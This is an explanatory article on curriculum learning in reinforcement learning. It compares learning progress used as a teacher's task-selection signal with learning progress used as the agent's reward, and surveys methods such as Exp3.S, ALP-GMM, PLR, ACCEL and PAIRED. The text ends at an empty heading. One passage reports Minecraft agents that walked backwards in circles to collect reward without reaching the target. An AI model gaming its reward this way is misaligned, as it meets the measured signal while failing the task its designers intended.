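# Learning progress as a teacher's signal and as an agent's reward in reinforcement learning

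## Reinforcement learning, curricula and learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which a learner is improving at something. A pupil whose spelling score rises from 20% to 30% in a week is making progress, while one who scores 95% every week is not. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A teaching program can use learning progress to choose the tasks on which the learner trains, or the training program can give it to the learner as a reward. The two uses can look similar from outside, since either way the learner ends up practising whatever it is currently improving at. But whether progress determines the learner's tasks or its reward may affect what kind of learner results.

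### Policy, reward and credit

The learner, called an *agent*, might control a robot arm or play a video game. At every step it observes the state of its environment and uses a rule, its *policy*, to choose an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable weights (written $\theta$) determine how probable each action is in each state. After acting, the agent receives a number called a *reward*. Someone has to decide what earns it. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls a reward extrinsic when an expert has written it for the specific task. A game's score and the distance left to a goal are examples.

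Training adjusts the agent to increase its *return*, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one attempt at a task). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, typically slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 3, which gives no reward, and uses it to open a door at step 40, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. For the agent to learn to pick up the key, the training algorithm has to assign some of the later reward to that action. This share is the action's *credit*. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, picking up the key gets a credit of $0.99^{37}$, or about 0.69. Everything else the agent did around step 3 gets roughly the same credit, including useless turns. It takes many episodes to show that success depended on the key and not on the turns.

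Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple algorithm of this kind, called REINFORCE, which changes the weights after each episode as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and $G_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$ is the return from step $k$ onward. The expression after $G_k$ is the direction to move the weights to make the same action more probable, and $\eta$ sets the size of the move. The factor $\gamma^{k-1}$ gives later steps slightly less weight. This update, called the policy-gradient update, makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that came after it. It leaves out rewards from before step $k$ because $a_k$ cannot change them. Most modern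 policy-gradient methods refine this update.

Programmers usually subtract from $G_k$ a *baseline*, an estimate of the return the agent should expect from that state. As Murphy shows, subtracting an amount that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, and a well-chosen amount reduces noise. An action then becomes more likely when the return is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

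The formula does not depend on why a reward was given, so a point for learning something would strengthen the preceding actions in the same way as a point for opening a door.

### Tasks, curricula and teachers

Many agents train on a set of tasks. The *task distribution* gives the probability that the training program will draw each task for the next episode. If this distribution changes during training, the resulting sequence of tasks is a *curriculum*. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) defines the curriculum problem as finding the sequence of learning situations that makes learning fastest, either over all the tasks or on one of them. The *teacher* is whatever process sets the distribution from outside the agent's policy, and the agent is its *student*. A teacher can be a person with a lesson plan, but in this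 field it is more often a short piece of code.

Take an agent with three tasks, where every success earns a reward of 1 and every failure earns 0:

| Task | Success rate a while ago | Success rate now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent has mastered it | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B: the agent is learning it | 20% | 30% | +0.10 |
| C: calling a fair coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the teacher draws the three tasks equally often, two thirds of the training does almost nothing. On A the agent nearly always succeeds, so a success is only 0.05 above the baseline and hardly changes the weights. On C, the coin flip, each result is 0.5 above or below the baseline, so every flip changes the weights a lot, but calling heads is no better than calling tails and the changes cancel on average. A teacher that looked for tasks of middling difficulty would choose C, with its 50% success rate, over B at 30%,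 even though only B's success rate is changing.

A teacher also has a more general reason to care about learning progress. Training time is limited and there are many things to learn, so it makes sense to spend the time where it will add most to what the learner can do. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven psychological theories of curiosity and finds that three of them, developed largely independently, start from this problem. Under specific assumptions, all three imply roughly that the learner should work on tasks where it is making progress. The assumptions matter because a task that takes long practice before the first success shows no progress in the meantime, and a teacher that looks only at recent progress cannot distinguish it from an unlearnable task like the coin flip.

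### Two ways to measure progress

For an agent that has tasks to succeed at, the natural thing to track is competence. Let $C(t)$ be the agent's success rate on a task at time $t$. Then over a stretch of training of length $n$

$$LP = C(t+n) - C(t)$$

and for B this comes to $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$. The figure belongs to a learner at a moment as much as to a task. Once the agent reaches 95% on B and stays there, B will have the same learning progress as A.

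In the older form, the learner has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and progress is the fall in the model's error, $E(t) - E(t+n)$, with the terms reversed because a lower error is better. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), give formulas for both forms and point out that being able to predict a situation may have little to do with being able to change it. An agent could learn to predict its own failures at a task very accurately, so that its prediction error would fall while its success rate stayed at zero.

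Either way, progress has to be measured by comparing errors on the same situation or on similar ones. Oudeyer and Kaplan call it nonsense to simply subtract the learner's average error over the last few minutes from its average over the few minutes before. Their example is a robot that stops trying to predict how a leaf will move in the wind and starts predicting the colour of a white wall. Its error drops sharply even though it has learned nothing. The same mistake in the three-task example would credit the agent with a gain of 0.65 for leaving B and going back to A. One remedy is to measure the error on a single situation just before and just after the model learns from it. Another is to sort situations into groups and track the average error within each group.

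Competence can also fall. Neural networks tend to lose old skills while they learn new ones, and a teacher would like to catch this early. Fournier and colleagues therefore use *absolute learning progress*, the size of the change with its sign removed. Their student is a simulated arm with two joints that must bring its tip to a target, and their tasks differ in how close counts as a hit, from 0.05 down to 0.02 in the simulator's units. Every 1000 steps they test the arm on ten random targets at each accuracy level, and they draw each level for training with probability

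$$P(i) = \frac{LP_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k LP_k^{\,\beta}}$$

where $LP_i$ is the absolute progress on level $i$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the teacher choosier (they settled on 4). The arm itself never receives any of this as reward: it gets 0 when it is within the required distance and −1 when it is not. For about the first 150,000 steps the loose levels showed the most progress and the teacher mostly served those, after which it moved to the strictest one. Arms trained this way learned faster and ended more accurate than arms that drew their levels at random. Those in turn beat arms that trained only at the strictest level, which was the level of the final test.

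Under this rule, if A slipped from 95% to 85% while the agent was training on B, the two tasks would have equal absolute progress and the teacher would split its time evenly between them. That is sensible for a teacher, but an agent rewarded for absolute progress could collect reward for losing a skill and again for relearning it. With signed progress, the rewards for the loss and the recovery would cancel, apart from a small difference due to discounting.

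Noise is a bigger problem than the zeros in the table suggest. Suppose the teacher compares the last thirty test flips of C with the thirty before them, about as many trials as Fournier and colleagues compare. The two averages will typically differ by about 0.10 in either direction by chance alone, which is as large as B's real improvement. Taking absolute values makes this worse, because lucky and unlucky swings no longer cancel over time. Learning progress is supposed to screen out the coin flip, but it does so only with enough test episodes or smoothing.

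### From a reward to a way of choosing tasks

Learning progress started out as a reward. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a controller that would earn reward whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. The controller was meant to seek out surprising situations until the model learned to predict them, then move on as the reward disappeared. This fails on task C because a model that predicts a fair coin will always be wrong half the time, so the reward never disappears and the controller has no incentive to move on.

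In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewarded the controller for improvement in the model's predictions instead of for their error. The reward was proportional to how much more reliable the predictions had just become, and was added to any ordinary reward for the task. Under this rule, a coin flip yields no reward on average, and neither does a situation the model already predicts reliably. In a small simulated world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber later summarized this history as a move from rewarding prediction errors in 1990 to rewarding predictor improvements in 1991.

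This system has two learners, a model and a controller. The controller is rewarded when the model improves, and its actions decide which examples the model sees next, so it already acts as a teacher for the model. Schmidhuber noticed this, and the 1991 paper closes by remarking that the principle could select training examples for any kind of learning system. For the controller, though, the model's progress is a reward in the full sense, credited to the controller's actions.

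Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, brought the idea to physical robots. They tracked the model's average error within groups of similar situations, because a comparison of its error just before and just after a single experience can be dominated by chance. The resulting quantity was again an internal reward, and the robot chose its actions to maximise it. Progress in competence has also been used as a reward. *Incremental learning of skill collections based on intrinsic motivation* (2013) describes a method by Stout and Barto that rewards an agent according to how fast its skill at reaching its own goals is improving.

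Learning progress later became a working method for choosing exercises as well. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, describe a tutoring program by Clement and colleagues that picked arithmetic exercises for seven- and eight-year-olds according to where each child's errors were falling fastest. In trials with 400 children from 11 schools, pupils of all levels got further with it than with a sequence designed by an expert teacher. Such a program can choose a child's exercises but cannot directly set the child's internal rewards, although its designers hoped that children would enjoy the exercises more because they were making progress, and so supply the reward themselves. The designer of an artificial student can control both the exercises and the reward, and must decide which to base on learning progress.

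### Where the 0.10 goes

Return to the three tasks, and suppose that the training program has just measured B's gain of 0.10.

It can pass the number to a teacher, which then stops drawing A and C and assigns B in every episode, while the agent still earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the short run, this lowers the agent's average reward from about 0.58, when the tasks were drawn equally often, to 0.30. But the agent's actions did not cause the change, so none of them gets credit or blame for it. Within an episode of B, the update strengthens whatever led to success, just as it would if B had been drawn by chance. A measure that changes how often tasks occur, but not the reward within them, is a *curriculum-level signal*.

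The program can instead add the number to the agent's reward. Suppose that each episode now begins in a hall with three doors, one for each task, and that the agent receives a reward of 0.10 for practising B. If it receives no other reward, the policy-gradient update will steadily make the agent more likely to choose B's door. The choice to practise B thus receives credit. A measure added to the reward in this way is an *agent-level signal*.

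Designers who use such a signal usually want the agent to do its tasks as well, and Oudeyer and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the rewards for progress and success. The weight determines whether the agent actually pursues progress. If progress counts the same as success, B's door is worth $0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40$, against 0.95 for A and 0.50 for the coin flip, so the agent does best by continuing to collect easy successes at A. Practising B becomes the best choice only if progress counts more than 6.5 times as much as success.

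The bonus must also depend on the agent's actions. If a teacher has already assigned B and the agent gets the 0.10 however it behaves, the bonus drops out of the average update, as a baseline does. An agent-level signal can shape the policy only through actions that affect the signal, such as picking a door or practising in a way that brings quicker improvement.

Whether learning progress is a teacher's signal or the agent's reward depends on whether it enters the reward, not on which part of the system measures it. A separate program could compute learning progress and give it to the agent as a reward, or the agent's own network could estimate it and pass it to a teacher. Oudeyer and Kaplan similarly separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a reward arises inside or outside the learner, and whether it is *intrinsic*, meaning roughly that it depends on how the learner's experiences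 compare with one another and not on what they mean. A pupil who does homework to get a good job years later has an internal but extrinsic motive.

The two uses also seem to differ here in the kind of agent they produce. An agent rewarded for choosing to practise may develop a stable, general tendency to choose whatever will make it more competent later, even if that means doing worse now. If the agent has only been rewarded for success on tasks that a teacher picked, it has never been rewarded directly for improving. But it has still had a great deal of training, and in some tasks it has to find something out or acquire a skill or a tool before it can succeed. Can an agent come to seek capability when learning progress is used only to choose its tasks, or must learning progress also be its reward?

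## Teachers that choose tasks for the agent

### One round of a progress-driven teacher

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) built a teacher that repeats one short cycle throughout training. Its students are neural networks that learn to predict sequences. Training lowers a network's *loss*, which is $-\log p$ on an example where the network gives probability $p$ to the correct output. Because the students only make predictions, they take no actions and earn no reward.

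The teacher keeps a weight $w_k$ for each of its $N$ tasks, starting at zero. Each round begins with a draw, in which task $k$ has probability

$$\pi(k) = 0.95 \times \frac{\exp(w_k)}{\exp(w_1) + \dots + \exp(w_N)} + \frac{0.05}{N}$$

The first part favours tasks with high weights. The second part picks a task uniformly at random in 5% of draws, the share used in the experiments, so with three tasks, each has at least a 1 in 60 chance of being picked on any draw.

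Next, the teacher takes a batch of examples $x$ from the chosen task, and the network trains on it, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The teacher then runs the network on the same batch again and records how far the loss fell. Graves and colleagues call this the *prediction gain*:

$$\nu = L(x,\theta) - L(x,\theta')$$

If the network gave the correct output a probability of 0.20 before the update and 0.25 after, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.39, a gain of 0.22. Some tasks take longer to process than others, so the teacher divides the gain by the length of the longest sequence in the batch to get a rate.

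These rates vary in size over a training run, so the teacher rescales them. It maps the 20th percentile of the rates so far to −1 and the 80th to 1, and clips anything outside that range. With percentiles of 0 and 0.04, a rate of 0.03 becomes 0.5 and a rate of 0.01 becomes −0.5. The teacher can therefore become less likely to choose a task that the network is still improving at, if the improvement is slow compared with other rates in the run so far.

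The rescaled number $r$ is a reward, but it goes to the teacher. Choosing a task is like choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown and keep changing, which mathematicians call a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The teacher sees only the payout of the task it drew. Its algorithm, Exp3.S, first estimates a reward $\tilde r_k$ for every task: $r/\pi(k)$ for the one it drew, and 0 for the rest. Dividing by the probability makes up for rare draws. A task that comes up one round in ten gets an adjustment ten times as large when it does. The new weights are

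$$w_k \leftarrow \log\left[(1-\alpha_t)\,e^{w_k+\eta \tilde r_k} + \frac{\alpha_t}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq k} e^{w_j+\eta \tilde r_j}\right]$$

Without the $\alpha_t$ terms, each weight rises by $\eta \tilde r_k$. With $\eta = 0.001$, if task B had a probability of one third and earned the maximum reward of 1, its weight would rise by 0.003 and its probability from 33.3% to 33.4%. The curriculum emerges from a very large number of these small changes. The terms with $\alpha_t$, which is $1/t$ in round $t$, share a little of each task's weight with the others, so that the probability of a task the teacher has long chosen only rarely can rise again when the network becomes ready to learn it.

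Prediction gain has a flaw that the coin flip exposes. Suppose that the network gives heads a probability of 50%, sees heads, and after the update gives it 51%. The loss on that flip has fallen by 0.02, but on a fresh flip the network does no better than before. Graves and colleagues show that, for a small training step of size $\lambda$ along the gradient $g$ of the loss,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nu] \approx \lambda\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

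The first term is the true expected progress on the task. The second is noise in the gradient, and it is the only term left for the coin flip. Measuring the gain on a second batch from the same task removes the bias this noise causes, but makes the estimate vary more from round to round. In the experiments with ordinary training, the biased version was still the most consistent signal.

In one test by Graves and colleagues, a network must repeat a random sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times, which makes 169 tasks. Networks trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. The best teacher's signal was an estimate of how much information the network's weights had absorbed, and the networks it taught solved the hardest task about twice as fast as networks whose tasks were drawn uniformly at random. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, networks taught with prediction gain learned faster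 and completed more tasks than those given uniform draws. Several other signals matched uniform draws or did worse. Graves and colleagues suggest that uniform draws are hard to beat because the tasks on which a network is improving fastest already dominate its updates.

### Teachers for agents that act

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied a similar scheme to reinforcement learning. Their teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a task since the student last practised it. Over a whole run these changes add up to the final scores, because each intermediate score enters once with a plus and once with a minus. A teacher that maximises its own total reward would therefore maximise how well the student ends up doing across all tasks. Training such a teacher properly would take many complete training runs, so they fall back on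 a running average for each task,

$$Q \leftarrow \alpha r + (1-\alpha) Q$$

and favour the tasks where $Q$ is furthest from zero in either direction. As with the absolute progress that Fournier and colleagues used, this brings back tasks that the student is forgetting. Since the averaging comes before the sign is dropped, lucky and unlucky coin flips largely cancel.

They tested a version that fits a line through recent scores. The five tasks were Minecraft mazes, ranging from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Agents that trained only on the four-room mazes made no progress. Agents trained with the teacher did about as well as those given a hand-tuned curriculum, and learned about ten times as fast as those given tasks drawn uniformly at random. Each result averages three runs, leaving out some that failed because the agent had found that walking backwards in circles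 in the first room earned almost as much reward as looking for the target.

Both of these teachers need a list of tasks. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, dealt with tasks that vary continuously, such as an obstacle course for a simulated walker in which the height and spacing of the stumps can take any value. The student never sees exactly the same course twice, so their teacher, ALP-GMM, compares each episode with the most similar earlier one:

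$$alp = \lvert r_{new} - r_{old} \rvert$$

It then fits a mixture of two to ten bell-shaped clusters to the last 250 courses and their progress values. To choose the next course, it picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress and draws a course from it. The teacher chooses one course in five at random to find new regions where the student has begun to improve.

After 20 million steps, walkers with this teacher had mastered 39.6% of the test courses, compared with 18.2% for walkers trained on random courses. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which made many more courses impossible, the figures were 34.3% and 12.6%. On a harder course with twelve parameters, the researchers' hand-designed curriculum led early on, but ALP-GMM ended at 80% and the curriculum at 68%. But the benefit depended on the student. A four-legged walker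 learned nearly all the stump courses even when they were chosen at random. A short-legged walker could manage few of them and did best with the hand-designed curriculum.

ALP-GMM takes the absolute value before it averages, so its formula does not separate changes due to chance from changes due to learning. Two flips of a fair coin differ half the time, so task C would have an average absolute progress of 0.5. For task B, an episode from when the agent succeeded 20% of the time differs from one at 30% with probability 0.38, so ALP-GMM would rate the coin flip above task B. Chance may have mattered less for the walkers, because their rewards are graded scores rather than wins and losses.

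### Progress in Minecraft, with a bonus

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest test of a progress-driven teacher covered here, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). Their agent had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request, from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require others first, so at any moment most tasks are either already easy or still too hard.

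Their teacher keeps two running averages of the agent's success on each item. The fast one follows recent results, and the slow one follows the fast one with a delay. Learning progress is the gap between the two. The teacher gives extra weight to progress on items with low success rates, because they care more about the agent starting to succeed at a new item than improving at a familiar one. It then devotes about 90% of practice to the highest-scoring fifth of the items.

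They chose progress over moderate difficulty because a task can look moderately difficult even after the agent has mastered it. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, its success rate will stay at 20% however skilled it becomes, and a teacher that picks moderately difficult tasks would assign jungle planks forever.

The results, counting an item as learned once the agent succeeds more than 5% of the time, were as follows:

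| Training | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Uniform draws, task reward only | 17 |
| Uniform draws, fixed exploration bonus | 43 |
| Uniform draws, bonus only for unmastered items | about 70 |
| Progress-driven teacher (gains only), same bonus | 79 |
| Progress-driven teacher (gains and losses), same bonus | 82 |

Each figure comes from a single run, since one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. The teacher that counted only gains was also unstable. When the agent happened to improve at finding an item on the surface, the teacher assigned more surface items, and the agent forgot how to find things underground until it began to make progress there again.

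Most of the improvement came from the bonus, which rewards the agent for obtaining items other than the one requested. In its final form, the bonus covers only items that the agent obtains less than 10% of the time when asked. It does not reward learning progress, since the reward for an item is the same whether or not the agent is getting better at obtaining it. But it does depend on the agent's competence, and it acts on the agent's reward while the teacher's signal acts on the choice of tasks. The experiment shows that a progress-driven teacher can add about 12 items to what such a bonus achieves, but it does not show what the teacher would achieve alone.

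### Teachers that look for regret

A teacher can also choose tasks by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return on a task and the agent's current return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on regret. In this setup, called *unsupervised environment design*, the developer supplies an unfinished environment, such as a maze with no walls, and a teacher fills in the details.

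Random walls rarely make an interesting maze. A teacher that tries to minimise the agent's return does no better, because it can always wall off the goal. Regret avoids this, since an impossible maze has a regret of zero: nobody could have done better. But computing it requires knowing the best possible policy for every maze. Their algorithm, PAIRED, uses a second agent as a stand-in. The student (the *protagonist*) and the second agent (the *antagonist*) both attempt each maze, and the estimated regret is the gap between their returns:

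$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

The teacher and the antagonist both receive this gap as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If both agents fail or both succeed equally well, the teacher's reward is zero. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Among these, the teacher does best by choosing easy mazes, because the antagonist finishes them quickly and reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the teacher has to find harder ones.

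Dennis and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the team of teacher and antagonist could gain by changing strategy, the protagonist follows a *minimax-regret* policy, meaning that its largest regret on any maze is as small as it can be. If some policy can solve every solvable maze, and success is worth clearly more than failure, a minimax-regret policy will solve them all too. Training may never reach the equilibrium, but agents trained this way solved 40% of trials in one hard, unfamiliar maze designed by a person and 18% in another. Agents trained against a teacher that minimised their return solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never solved either maze.

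Such teachers leave the student's reward alone, and this is in effect true of the protagonist too, although its reward subtracts the antagonist's return on the same maze. The protagonist's actions cannot change that return, so subtracting it works like the baseline in the policy-gradient update, and the average update is the same as with the ordinary task reward.

### Keeping levels and editing them

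Learning to design good mazes is itself a hard reinforcement learning problem. A simpler teacher can generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used this method, called PLR, on games whose levels a program creates from a number. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state. These errors should be small on levels the agent has mastered or that are far beyond it, because returns there match the estimates, and larger on levels at the edge of its ability.

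When PLR replays a level, it draws from a mixture:

$$P_{replay} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

$P_C$ favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. $P_S$ ranks the levels by score and weights each by $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best on the main benchmark, the top level gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the agent replays it intensively until its score drops. Jiang and colleagues therefore require a level's score to fall as the agent revisits it. On a coin flip this score would never fall, because an accurate value function predicts 0.5 and the result is always 0 or 1, so the error stays at 0.5.

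On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, agents trained with this teacher scored 28% higher on new levels than agents trained on levels drawn uniformly at random. The teacher of Matiisen and colleagues, which chooses levels by the slope of recent returns, improved on uniform sampling by only 3%. Each game had 200 training levels, so the agent seldom returned to any one of them, which may have made the slope too noisy to be very useful. The replay rule is still used, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the same mixture of score and staleness.

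Jiang and colleagues described their score as "learning potential". Later work reinterpreted PLR as a search for levels with high regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified PLR to give it a guarantee like PAIRED's, and *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the modified version as keeping a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. In this version, the agent plays new random levels only so that the teacher can score them, and it trains only on replayed levels.

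Random generation may still almost never produce a level at the right difficulty. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that edits existing levels. It starts with simple ones, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent then tries the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. Small edits to a level at the edge of the agent's ability tend to produce others near that edge, and over many generations the rooms turn into intricate mazes.

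On mazes far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while agents from the other methods failed. Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with ALP-GMM on walking courses with five parameters. On the standard difficult course, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 65% of episodes, compared with 20% for ALP-GMM's and 21% for PLR's. This result supports editing, but it doesn't clearly favor regret over learning progress, because PLR also uses regret and did about as well as ALP-GMM.

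### Learnability, and what each measure does with a coin flip

It is doubtful that these teachers find regret at all. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual regret estimates with the agent's actual success rate on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels it always failed to levels it always solved. One estimate, the best return seen on a level minus the return the value function predicts, rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to whether the agent solved the level only some of the time. PLR's later score, the average of the positive value errors, did a little better but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is inaccurate when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. When they computed something close to true regret, it worked well as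 a guide.

In its place they propose *learnability*. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The teacher scores each level's learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from and $1-p$ is how much the agent still has to gain. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The teacher regularly tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and mixes them with new random ones for training. In the single-agent navigation task and a standard maze benchmark, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained with PLR and ACCEL when each was tested on its own worst levels.

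Learnability is easy to confuse with learning progress. The table below applies four measures to the three earlier tasks, assuming that a perfect agent would always succeed at A and B. It also includes a task D, which a perfect agent could solve but this agent has never solved.

| Task | Success rate now | Learning progress | True regret | Learnability | Best return seen minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
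| A: mastered | 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: being learned | 30% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| C: coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D: no success yet | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the coin flip (C), true regret agrees with learning progress, because no policy can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. Learnability gives C the highest score. The last column is a common estimate of regret, but after one lucky call it is calculated as if the agent could always win. As Kanitscheider and colleagues pointed out, such an estimate favours tasks with a large element of chance, where the best return came from luck. B has the highest score in this column for now, but its score will fall as the agent improves. Once the agent succeeds at B more than half the time, the coin flip will have the highest score and keep it.

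Rutherford and colleagues limit learnability to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, which excludes the coin flip. If a level always responds in the same way to the same actions, an agent that solves it only sometimes must be acting differently when it succeeds, so it has something to learn.

True regret differs from learning progress on task D. It is at its maximum there, although the agent may learn nothing from practice that never succeeds. PAIRED's estimate would be 0 if the antagonist also fails, and up to 1 if the antagonist has found the solution. None of the other three measures can distinguish D from an impossible task.

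### Problems for language models

The same choice arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. Kanitscheider and colleagues used programming as an example of why the order of tasks matters, because a model that cannot yet write valid code fails every test and gets no useful feedback.

A common training method samples several answers to each problem and uses their average score as the baseline. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the baseline and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With eight answers, the chance of getting a mix of right and wrong ones is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. A teacher that selects problems by success rate can therefore save much computation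 without measuring learning progress.

But it can also select problems where the model's success is down to chance. A model that guesses at a four-option question is right 25% of the time, which gives a learnability of 0.19, almost the same as B's. A wrong answer key could have a similar effect. Measuring progress would reveal such problems, but only if the model attempts them repeatedly during training. With a very large problem set, a teacher would have to track progress on groups of similar problems instead, much as Oudeyer and colleagues did with their robots' experiences.

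### What one step of progress is worth

Even a perfect measurement of progress on each task would not settle which one to choose. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out what is missing. Let $P(m;\pi_i)$ be the agent's performance on task $m$ after $i$ rounds of training, and $w(m)$ the importance of that task. The total improvement over $N$ rounds is then a sum of one-round improvements:

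$$\sum_m w(m)\,\big[P(m;\pi_N) - P(m;\pi_0)\big] = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_m w(m)\,\big[P(m;\pi_{i+1}) - P(m;\pi_i)\big]$$

Each bracket on the right is the learning progress on one task in one round. A teacher that always picks the task with the most progress considers only the chosen task's own bracket, and it uses past progress to predict the next round's. Pappalardo and colleagues show that, if these predictions rank the tasks correctly, the choice is optimal under three conditions: all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising one does not change how much the agent can learn later.

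In general the conditions fail, and the value of practising $m$ has three parts: the weighted progress on $m$ itself, the weighted progress or loss it causes on every other task in the same round, and the progress it makes possible in later rounds if the teacher chooses well from then on. Suppose a few more rounds on B, with progress of 0.10 in each, would let the agent make its first progress on D. Another task gives progress of 0.12 a round but doesn't help with any other task. A progress-driven teacher would pick that task, although B might be worth far more. The last two parts are also why a curriculum is useful, since the main value of practising an easy task is often that it helps with harder ones.

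Measuring these effects directly would require a lot of extra training, so Pappalardo and colleagues use a large language model to predict them. Before training starts, the model estimates which tasks would help with which others, based on descriptions of the tasks and the learner. During training, the teacher multiplies each task's measured progress by a factor that combines the task's own importance with the value of the unsolved tasks it may lead to. A second set of predictions estimates whether a task with no successes so far, like D, is within reach.

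The tests used 256 goals in Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. When the aim was to reach a single difficult goal, the method made substantial progress on goals where an ordinary progress-driven teacher made little or none. When the aim was to do well on all 256, the gains were modest for an agent that could use only basic actions. They were larger for an agent that could use behaviours it had already learned, for which one skill helps more directly in learning the next.

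### What the student is rewarded for

These teachers barely change the student's own objective. Graves and colleagues' networks minimise their prediction loss. Portelas and colleagues' walkers are rewarded for moving forward and penalised for wasted effort, and in PLR and ACCEL the agent learns from the level's own reward. PAIRED subtracts from the student's reward an amount that the student cannot influence. Matiisen and colleagues added a penalty for moving backwards to stop the circling, but the penalty is unrelated to learning progress. Even the Minecraft bonus rewards the agent for obtaining items, not for improving.

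In Graves and colleagues' algorithm, the bandit receives the reward for progress, and the network does not. The terminology can obscure this, because they call the algorithm "Intrinsically Motivated Curriculum Learning" and refer to progress as a reward throughout.

The teacher's choice of tasks still determines which skills the student practises, and it can affect which goal the student learns to pursue when several would earn the same reward. But none of these systems rewards an action for making the student learn faster. If the student does learn to seek capability, that tendency has to come from what the tasks themselves reward.

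## XLand and its several training signals

The Minecraft experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues combined a teacher's signal with a bonus for the agent. XLand, a training system DeepMind built in 2021, combines five signals. It chooses tasks to suit the agent's current ability, but none of its signals measures how fast the agent is improving, even though writers often cite it as a curriculum driven by learning progress. The following table lists each signal separately, based on *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021).

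| Signal | What the program measures | What the result affects |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Whether the agent's goal holds at this step | The agent's reward |
| Self reward-play (early training only) | Whether the goal has just started or stopped holding | The agent's reward, in place of task reward |
| Task filter | Scores of the agent and of a random policy on a proposed task | Which tasks the agent trains on |
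| Population-based training | Scores on held-out tasks | Which agents the program copies |
| Distillation | How far the agent's choices differ from an earlier agent's | The agent's weights, through imitation |

### Games, worlds and task reward

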